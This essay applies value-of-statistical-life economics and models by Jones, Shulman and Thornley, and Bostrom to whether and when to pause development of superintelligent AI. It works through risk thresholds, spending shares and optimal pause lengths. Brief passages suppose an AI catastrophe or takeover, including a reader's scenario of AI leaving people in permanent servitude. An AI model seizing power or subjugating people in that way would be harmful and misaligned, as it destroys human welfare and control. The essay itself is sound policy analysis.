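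That figure is somewhat out of date because agencies raise their values as prices and incomes rise. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025.

### A price for the whole world

*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) reports that most people live in countries with little direct evidence on the value of reducing mortality risk. Viscusi and Masterman collected 953 wage-based estimates from 14 countries, none of them among the poorest. The estimates from outside the United States looked suspicious because they averaged $15.6 million, compared with $13 million for the American ones, even though the workers earned about 30 percent less. Viscusi and Masterman think researchers elsewhere had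 used American results to judge whether their own were plausible.

For poorer countries, economists therefore usually take a well-measured value and scale it by income:

VSL in a country = base VSL × (income in that country / income in the base country)^e.

The exponent e is the income elasticity, or how quickly the VSL rises with income. If e is 1, people with half the income have half the VSL. Viscusi and Masterman estimate that e is 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States, so the VSL there rises more slowly than income.

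Hammitt and Robinson (2011) warn in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* that applying American elasticities to much poorer populations gives nonsensical answers. Suppose people in a country earn 600 dollars a year, about a hundredth of what Americans earn. With an elasticity of 0.5, their value per statistical life (VSL) would be a tenth of the American figure, or about 960,000 dollars. That implies they would pay 960 dollars, more than a year's income, to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. With an elasticity of 1, they would pay 96 dollars, which is at least possible.

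Using an income elasticity of 1, Viscusi and Masterman calculate the value of a statistical life in 189 countries, from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. Their averages are $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million for high-income countries. Weighting these averages by population gives a world average of a little over $1.5 million.

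The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* uses about 2,400 more recent estimates from surveys, wages and purchases. It puts the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about 1 million dollars for low- and middle-income countries as a group and 7.1 million for OECD members. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the world average at 2.7 million, after adjusting for the incomes of the world's population. The unadjusted figure was higher, at 5.5 million, because the studies come disproportionately from rich countries.

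A reasonable worldwide value per life is therefore about 1.5 to 2.7 million dollars, so the 1 million in the reference case is on the low side. The choice of value changes the threshold for an extinction-level runaway as follows.

| Value of each life | Where the value comes from | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | Burundi (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.76% |
| $107,000 | Low-income countries (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.32% |
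| $1 million | Reference case | 0.034% |
| $2.7 million | World average (OECD) | 0.013% |
| $14.2 million | United States (Department of Transportation) | 0.0024% |

Even someone who priced every life on Earth at Burundi's value would halt at a probability below 1 percent.

### The objection to pricing lives by income

By Viscusi and Masterman's figures, saving one person in Bermuda is worth as much as saving about 400 people in Burundi, which many people find repugnant.

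Economists can reply that the VSL only reflects the trade-offs people would make for themselves. If Burundi's government spent money on road safety as though each life were worth $10 million, it would take money its citizens would rather spend on food or school fees. This reply is good when the same people pay for the safety and benefit from it, but weak when some people put others at risk. Burundians have almost no say in whether anyone builds superhuman AI, and they would pay little to prevent it because they have little money, not because they care less about staying alive.

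The OECD recommends separate national values in most cases, but says a single value may be more appropriate when countries adopt a common policy or a policy affects many countries, as with climate change. OHE's *What is a life worth in climate policy?* describes new consensus guidance on the health effects of climate action, which leaves the choice to analysts but asks them to justify it openly.

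If everyone dies, pricing each life by income gives the same total loss as pricing every life at the world average, but the choice matters a great deal when a catastrophe kills only some people. Suppose a runaway would kill 83 million people, 1 percent of humanity. At the average value of a life in low-income countries, the loss is 8.9 trillion dollars, and a halt is justified if the probability of the catastrophe is above 32 percent. At the average for rich countries, the loss is 531 trillion dollars and the threshold is 0.54 percent. The same number of deaths would therefore justify a halt at about one-sixtieth of the probability if the victims lived in rich countries.

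The cost of a halt raises the same problem, since losing 100 dollars hurts a poor person more than a rich one. One remedy weights each dollar in inverse proportion to the income of the person who gains or loses it. If VSL is proportional to income (an elasticity of 1), these weights cancel the differences in VSL, and every life counts equally. C then depends on who bears the losses. A halt that mostly hurt shareholders in AI companies would have a lower C than one that deprived poor patients of cheap medical advice, even if the dollar losses were the same.

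### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the values Americans place on their lives directly to AI. He begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones does not argue that 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier study, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 percent of people.

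With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person. That is more than annual American GDP per person, which is about 85,000 dollars, but the payment would protect perhaps 40 years of life. If the danger came once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

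The 100,000 dollars is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety for several years, and then faces a single chance of extinction. Safety spending lowers that chance. The person should keep spending until another dollar would buy less in expected future life than it costs in present enjoyment. At that point,

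s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where

- s is the share of income that goes to safety.
- δ is the risk of extinction.
- V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. For an American it is about 180, which is 10 million dollars divided by 56,000.
- η is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

If η is only 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so even weakly effective safety work would justify spending 1.8 percent of income.

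In the full model, effectiveness falls as spending grows. Jones writes the risk as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly money removes that share. His baseline is a 1 percent risk after ten years, half of it removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations.

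With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
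| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Each life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend falls if money becomes either less or more effective, because less is worth buying when spending hardly works, and less is needed when it works very well.

For the last row, Jones adds one future generation, as large as the present one, and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples what is at stake. Spending rises by a factor of less than two, because each further dollar buys less safety and cuts deeper into consumption.

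Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Average spending was 8.1 percent of GDP, and in about two-thirds of runs it was at least 1 percent. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4 percent and cut the share of runs with zero spending to 15 percent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1 percent of American GDP at more than 310 billion dollars a year and called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

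This model assumes that AI development continues however much people spend on safety, so it leaves out the benefits of AI that a halt would forgo. Jones weighed those benefits separately in a 2024 model of growth and extinction risk. His inputs can still be used in the rule for a halt. His 1 percent is the overall chance of catastrophe, p × q, so with the reference value of 75 percent for q, p would be 1.3 percent, nearly 40 times the reference threshold. A halt that cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent removes 47 percent of it, close to the half that Jones assumes spending could remove.

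### Lashkari's doubts

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions most of its inputs. Covid killed identifiable people and the costs of fighting it were fairly clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and nobody is sure what safety spending would achieve. Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change. Its trends are easier to predict, yet Americans spend only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it. But what a country spends is weak evidence of what it should spend, and this is equally true of the 4 percent for Covid.

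Lashkari also doubts the surveys behind the risk estimates. People handle small probabilities badly, their answers depend on how researchers word the question, and critics say the organisers of one large survey framed it around existential risk. These doubts matter more for Jones's spending shares than for a trillion-dollar halt. In the reference case, the halt would still be worth its cost if Jones's 1 percent risk estimate were 30 times too high.

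He also points out that most proposals for making AI safer would slow its development, which matters more for a halt. The cost of safety is therefore hard to separate from the benefits lost by having less AI.

Lashkari also asks about catastrophes that do not kill, such as mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of meaningful work. The VSL does not measure the loss from these, or from a takeover that leaves everyone alive.

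He ends with two questions about how to decide. Someone who distrusts every probability might plan for the worst one that seems plausible. That person would spend nothing on safety, rather than more, because in the worst version of Jones's model the spending achieves nothing. A decision-maker will also learn more as AI develops, but waiting to learn makes sense only if the evidence arrives while a halt could still work.

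### Acting on ordinary valuations

While Jones asks what a typical person would want, Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether a specific set of measures would pass the test that US agencies already apply to regulations. The measures include better protective equipment, vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new germs, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and AI safety research. They estimate that together the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

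They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population is below 9 billion, so each person has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one.

- Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
- At 7 million dollars each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
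- Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years, as though all the benefit came at the end, leaves 646 billion dollars.

The benefit exceeds the cost even counting only Americans, and about 80 percent of it would go to Americans already alive. With less cautious inputs (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

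The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their cautious inputs, the measures would break even at about 0.06 points, which leaves modest room for error. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety, so the result provides little information about AI alone.

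A similar calculation also supports a large country paying for a halt on its own behalf. If Americans paid the whole trillion dollars and counted only their own 330 million lives, at 14.2 million dollars each, their threshold would be about 0.06 percent.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary valuations of life even if future generations matter enormously. If a government treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad, it would have to accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to stay away from risky fields, and build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently isolated from the world and trained to rebuild it. Voters would reject this. Under ordinary valuations, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

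Shulman and Thornley also think that a government would lose little safety by using ordinary valuations, because the measures that reduce extinction risk most cheaply already pass the cost-benefit test, and further measures add less and less. Suppose the risk of an engineered germ escaping and causing a catastrophe is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the chance of an escape, and monitoring would halve the chance of an escape becoming a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only a quarter of a point more. Concern for the future can still count if people will pay for it. If Americans would each give 5 dollars a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government should spend 1.65 billion dollars a year on them.

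Their claim about voters is convincing, but it concerns what democracies can do, not how bad extinction would be. Their claim about diminishing returns fits a list of modest measures better than a halt, which is a single expensive step that might remove risk cheaper steps could not. Even so, in the reference case, people who value only the living already have reason to halt if the probability is above 0.034 percent. Longtermists would have to ask them for an extra sacrifice only at lower probabilities.

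### When everyone is at risk at once

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from how individuals trade money against small risks of death. The worked example multiplies it by the number of people alive today, which gives 8.3 quadrillion dollars. That is roughly seventy years of world output, more than anyone could pay.

Someone who would pay 50 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death does not have 5 million dollars to avoid certain death. As they spend more on safety, each remaining dollar matters more to them, so they offer less for each further reduction in risk. The VSL therefore differs from the most they would pay to avoid certain death, which is everything they own. It also differs from the amount they would demand to accept certain death, since most people would not do so for any sum.

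Jones's assumptions show where the multiplication stops working. In his model, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Suppose people must pay for safety out of one year's consumption, and their remaining life is worth 180 times that consumption. If the most they would pay to remove a risk r of death is a share a of that year's consumption, then a / (1 − a) = 180 × r, which gives these results.

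| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk, share of a year's consumption | Most that people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% |

Multiplying the risk of death by the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives almost exactly the right answer when the risk is small, but an answer about 19 times too high when the risk is 10 percent.

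Near the threshold, at a 0.034 percent chance of a runaway, a halt would lower each person's risk of death by about 1.2 in 10,000 and would cost about 120 dollars a person. Economists measure the VSL using risks of about that size, so the total of 8.3 quadrillion dollars is a sound basis for finding the threshold for a trillion-dollar halt, although nobody would pay that sum.

The formula gives too low a threshold when a halt is very expensive. On the same assumptions, the correct threshold is 1 / (1 − a) times the formula's, where a is the halt's cost as a share of the world's annual consumption. The correction is negligible for a halt that costs a trillion dollars, which is about 1 percent of annual consumption. The correct threshold would be twice the formula's if a halt cost half of a year's consumption, and ten times the formula's if it cost nine-tenths.

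The price itself may also be wrong. Hammitt's *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality Risk* notes that the usual American VSL may be too high for a pandemic, because the risks can be large, the victims are mostly old and people have lost income. It may also be too low, because people plausibly pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded, uncertain and catastrophic. An AI catastrophe would be all three, and it would not mainly kill the old. But the evidence for such a premium is thin, and the OECD recommends against adjusting the VSL for the type of risk.

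Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths. People who buy a bicycle helmet expect their families to outlive them if it fails. In an extinction, they would also lose their children, their communities and the work they hoped would last. Wage studies do not measure these added losses, so the loss to people now alive is probably larger than the sum of their individual VSLs.

Small risks are not ideal for measurement either, because survey respondents often offer to pay about the same amount for risk reductions of very different sizes. In *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) suspect that the reductions are too small to mean much to respondents, and propose a method that uses larger ones.

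Some economists ask what share of its consumption a society would give up to avoid a catastrophe, so the answer cannot exceed what people can afford. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that deaths need special treatment because they take all well-being from some people, whereas a fall in consumption slightly reduces everyone's. In *Welfare costs of catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) convert a mass loss of life into the fall in consumption that would be equally bad. They calculate that people would give up 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because pandemics can also cause deep recessions. For comparison, the reference halt would cost about 1 percent of one year's consumption.

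### Thresholds for three sizes of loss

An AI disaster might do about as much damage as Covid did in the United States. Cutler and Summers, in *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*, put that damage at 16 trillion dollars. Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion* (2020) breaks the total down into 7.6 trillion for lost output, 4.4 trillion for deaths, 2.6 trillion for lasting illness and 1.6 trillion for mental health. Harvard Gazette's *What might COVID cost the U.S.?* (2020) reports that the two economists assumed 625,000 American deaths and, to be conservative, valued each life at 7 million dollars instead of the usual 10 million.

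With the reference halt, the thresholds are as follows.

| Loss if the runaway ends in catastrophe | Damage at $1 million a life | Threshold | Threshold at $2.7 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-sized loss | $16 trillion (fixed) | 18% | 18% |
| Death of 1 percent of people | $83 trillion | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Extinction | $8.3 quadrillion | 0.034% | 0.013% |

Counting only the lost output from Covid would raise the threshold in the top row to 38 percent. Using the actual number of American deaths, which Jones gives as 1.3 million, would lower it to about 14 percent.

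A decision-maker who is unsure which loss to expect should average the damage, not the thresholds. If a catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of being Covid-sized and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the average damage is about 844 trillion dollars, which gives a threshold of 0.34 percent. The Covid-sized outcome is nine times as likely but contributes less than 2 percent of the average.

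## When delay also costs people their lives

The trillion-dollar cost of a halt in the reference case may leave out the greatest harm, which is lost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and old age. If advanced AI would have cured them, some people will die because its development was halted.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people now alive, and assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would greatly extend their lives unless it killed them. Without it, nearly everyone alive today will die within decades, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

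### Launching now or never

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence now or give it up forever. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007).

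If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, 60 would replace 1,400 and the limit would fall to 33 percent.

The general formula also allows for life getting better:

x < 1 − (w₀ × m₁) / (w₁ × m₀),

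where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and w₀ and w₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after.

| Years left after a successful launch | Limit if life is as good as now | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the reference case, an unhalted runaway has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If success brought 1,400 years of life, people would live 350 years on average, compared with 40 under a permanent halt. Someone who accepted these assumptions and cared only about life expectancy would let a known runaway continue rather than give up superintelligence forever. If success brought only 60 years, the average would fall to 15, and the permanent halt would be better.

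### How long to wait

A halt need not be permanent. Bostrom next supposes that people can choose when to launch. While they wait, safety research lowers the risk, but people keep dying. If they launch after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − x₀e^(−kt)) / m₁.

Here x₀ is the risk of launching today and k is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The part before the plus sign is the time people live while waiting. The rest is the share of people who survive the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

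Another year of waiting costs some people their chance of a long life, and makes the launch safer for everyone else. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If people have 40 years left to live, m₀ is 2.5 percent a year. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, k is about 0.105 and x* is 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent reaches that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years. The best waits in this basic model are as follows.

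| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. A short wait provides most of the benefit if the work goes quickly, and if the work hardly helps, people die during the wait for very little added safety.

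However, the model overstates deaths in the early years, so short delays would cause fewer deaths than the table implies. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, but only about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Putting 0.75 percent into the formula lowers x* from 18.6 to about 6 percent and lengthens the best wait for a 20 percent risk from eight months to 11 years. The death rate for people now alive would rise as they age, so the right values lie between the results for the two rates.

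Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. The 1,400 years then count as about 33 years today, and the 40 years count as 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. If waiting is possible, the best length of time to wait increases.

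If life after the launch is much better than life now, people have a reason to hurry. If the improvement is large enough, discounting itself favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom models this by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from studies of health choices. A person with these preferences would accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death for a 60 percent chance to double that total. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they should wait longer than his figures suggest.

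The next table adds these changes one at a time.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
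| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80%, falling 50% a year | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

How people value later years hardly affects the best time to launch when safety work goes quickly. But if the work goes slowly, people who value those years differently can reach conclusions as far apart as launching at once and waiting for decades.

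Even in the more cautious versions, the risk at launch is high. With all three changes, and if the risk falls 10 percent a year, someone who starts with a risk of 50 percent or more waits years and then launches with about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

### A short pause late in development

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Until the most capable systems exist, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once those systems exist, researchers can test them directly and use them to help with the work. They would probably solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow.

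Bostrom models the decline in risk with a schedule that starts when the system is ready. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, which removes about 30 percent of it. The remaining risk then falls by 25 percent over the next year, by 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and by 2 percent a year after that.

On this schedule a short pause is often best. If the system were ready today and later progress were 5 percent a year, the best pause would be about four months at a risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when he assumes that progress slows down. He has reasons for the general shape of the schedule but no measurements behind its numbers, so the precise lengths mean little.

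According to this model, people should often speed up the earlier stages too if they can, and pause once the system is built, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally be ready in five years, safety work until then would cut the risk by 5 percent a year, and the risk today is 20 percent. The best plan is then to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

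Testing helps people decide when to end the pause. In a version of the model where nobody knows how dangerous the system is, people launch sooner if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent.

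An intelligence explosion is a difficult case for this advice, because the late pause works only if people can still stop when AI is good enough to speed up its own development. In a fast explosion, that stage might last only weeks. Hurrying to reach that stage would also leave less time to build the tools needed to halt development.

### The threshold counted in lives

At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year halt costs about 62 million lives, if AI would have saved those people. That is 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Measuring both C and D in lives, the threshold is

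p* = 62 million / (0.35 × 8.3 billion) ≈ 2.1 percent.

This threshold is about sixty times the 0.034 percent in the reference case, although the same 8.3 billion people are at risk. The price put on a life hardly matters now, because it multiplies both the lives lost to the delay and the lives the halt could save. At 1 million dollars a life, the 62 million deaths from the delay would count as a loss of 62 trillion dollars, so the trillion-dollar cost of the halt adds very little.

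This calculation holds even if the cures don't arrive immediately. If they would take ten years to develop after the launch, a one-year halt would make people wait 11 years, and a year's worth of people who could have lived would still die.

Whether AI would really save them matters much more. With a 10 percent chance that it would, the halt causes 6.2 million deaths on average and the threshold is 0.21 percent, or 0.25 percent including the trillion dollars. The deaths outweigh the money if the chance is above about 1.6 percent. If AI would certainly save them but give them only 20 more years each, while everyone else could expect 60, the threshold would be about 0.7 percent, counting years of life instead of lives.

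The timing of the halt also matters. On Bostrom's schedule, a 1.3-year pause that begins when the system is ready would lower the risk from 75 to 39 percent, almost the same fall as in the reference case. It would lead to about 81 million deaths, which gives a threshold of 2.7 percent. An equally long pause at an earlier stage, when safety work lowers the risk by only 5 percent a year, would lower the risk from 75 to 70 percent, and the threshold would be 20 percent.

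Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent. Suppose a one-year halt has a 1 percent chance of never ending, in which case people would live 40 more years instead of 1,400. The expected loss is equivalent to about 81 million lives, more than the deaths during the year itself, and including it raises the threshold from 2.1 to 4.9 percent. He expects this danger to be greatest under a strictly enforced global ban and smallest when a leading company uses its own lead to pause, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

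### Longer lives and higher incomes

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) reaches a similar result using an economic model of how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In the model, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth accepting depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

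| Value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes twice as much | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | With the death rate halved as well |
|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If extra money quickly loses its value as people get richer, no amount of it can compensate for much risk of death. Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 percent only to 7.1 percent. Longer life does not have this problem, because both the gain and the possible loss are years of life.

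Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* why the figures with longer lives are close to 25 percent. Suppose people discount their own future by 1 percent a year. With a death rate of 1 percent, the rest of their lives is worth 1 / 0.02, or 50 years today. At half that death rate, it is worth 1 / 0.015, or about 67 years. The gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 1 − 50/67, or about 25 percent.

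Bostrom's limit is so much higher mainly because he assumes lives become 35 times longer rather than twice as long. If the acceptable risk is 29 percent, people facing a runaway should reject both the 75 percent risk in the reference case and the 40 percent risk that remains after a halt. They would have reason to extend the halt until the risk fell further. Under Bostrom's simplest assumptions, they would prefer either risk to giving up AI forever.

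Jones points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

His calculation also concerns a single choice between using AI and never using it. Houlden adds the option of a pause and assumes 2 percent yearly growth without AI. In one version, AI produces 30 percent growth with a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and a six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause helps only if extra money keeps much of its value to people as they get richer, and if they also discount the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3 percent, and in other cases it slightly reduces that value.

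Houlden later corrected an error in the code for calculating the best length of pause, and found that pausing was worthwhile in more cases than the original results showed. These calculations count slower growth as the downside of waiting, but leave out the people who might die before AI could save them. Including those deaths would make a pause look worse.

### What people want besides a longer life

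In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what living people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel. He thought AI could also help people understand the world. He accepted that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis.

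That wish could change the answer a great deal. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date moves from eight months to 11 years away. Remaining life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,010, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19 to 6 percent. Someone who cared even moderately about humanity's survival would probably accept that tradeoff.

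Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this discussion took place, raised the more basic objection that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a plausible ethics. He added that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they serve all possible future people equally.

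Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. He is right that few voters or politicians would be indifferent to extinction, even if everyone now alive could first live out a normal life. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if future people count.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire. But readers could easily quote his advice to move quickly towards capable AI without the assumptions behind it.

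### Who gains and who takes the risk

The best time to launch differs from person to person, even though a launch exposes everyone to the same risk of death. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 9 years left gains life expectancy if the risk is below 69 percent, but a child with 70 years left gains only if it is below 22 percent.

Bostrom agrees that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worse off therefore favours launching sooner, since they have less to lose and many cannot wait. One objection is that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, so the young should come first. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because so many old people are ill or lonely, which AI might change. Even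 now, more than two-thirds of surveyed hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

This is a good reason to count the interests of the old fully, but a weaker reason to let them, or anyone acting for them, put children's lives at risk. Average life expectancy also hides how unequally a gain might be distributed. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. If an AI killed 96 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years, the average would rise from 40 years to 56. The AI would then pass the simplest test, though hardly anyone would call the result an improvement.

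### Cures that fail, or that arrive without AI

In the models, a launch leads either to long, healthy lives or to immediate death. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing as cousin_it, pointed out that AI could also leave people worse off than dead, for example in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. If failure meant 1,400 years that were each as bad as a normal year is good, the highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

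Other readers objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Medicine could slow ageing, or people could have their bodies frozen in the hope that someone would later revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait. But he noted that research on ageing has been slow and that almost nobody chooses to be frozen, even though the technology might already work. He added that waiting also has dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

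By his own figures, better medicine would justify a much longer pause. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready today with an 80 percent risk, and the best pause is 6.3 years. If other treatments had already cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 18 years at a 3 percent discount rate and almost 34 years at 1.5 percent.

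## Counting the people who would never be born

Every figure for D so far counts only people who are alive now. If AI killed all of them, no one would be born afterwards, and some philosophers consider that a far greater loss than the deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As The New York Review of Books recounts, he compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because killing the last 1 percent would destroy humanity's future.

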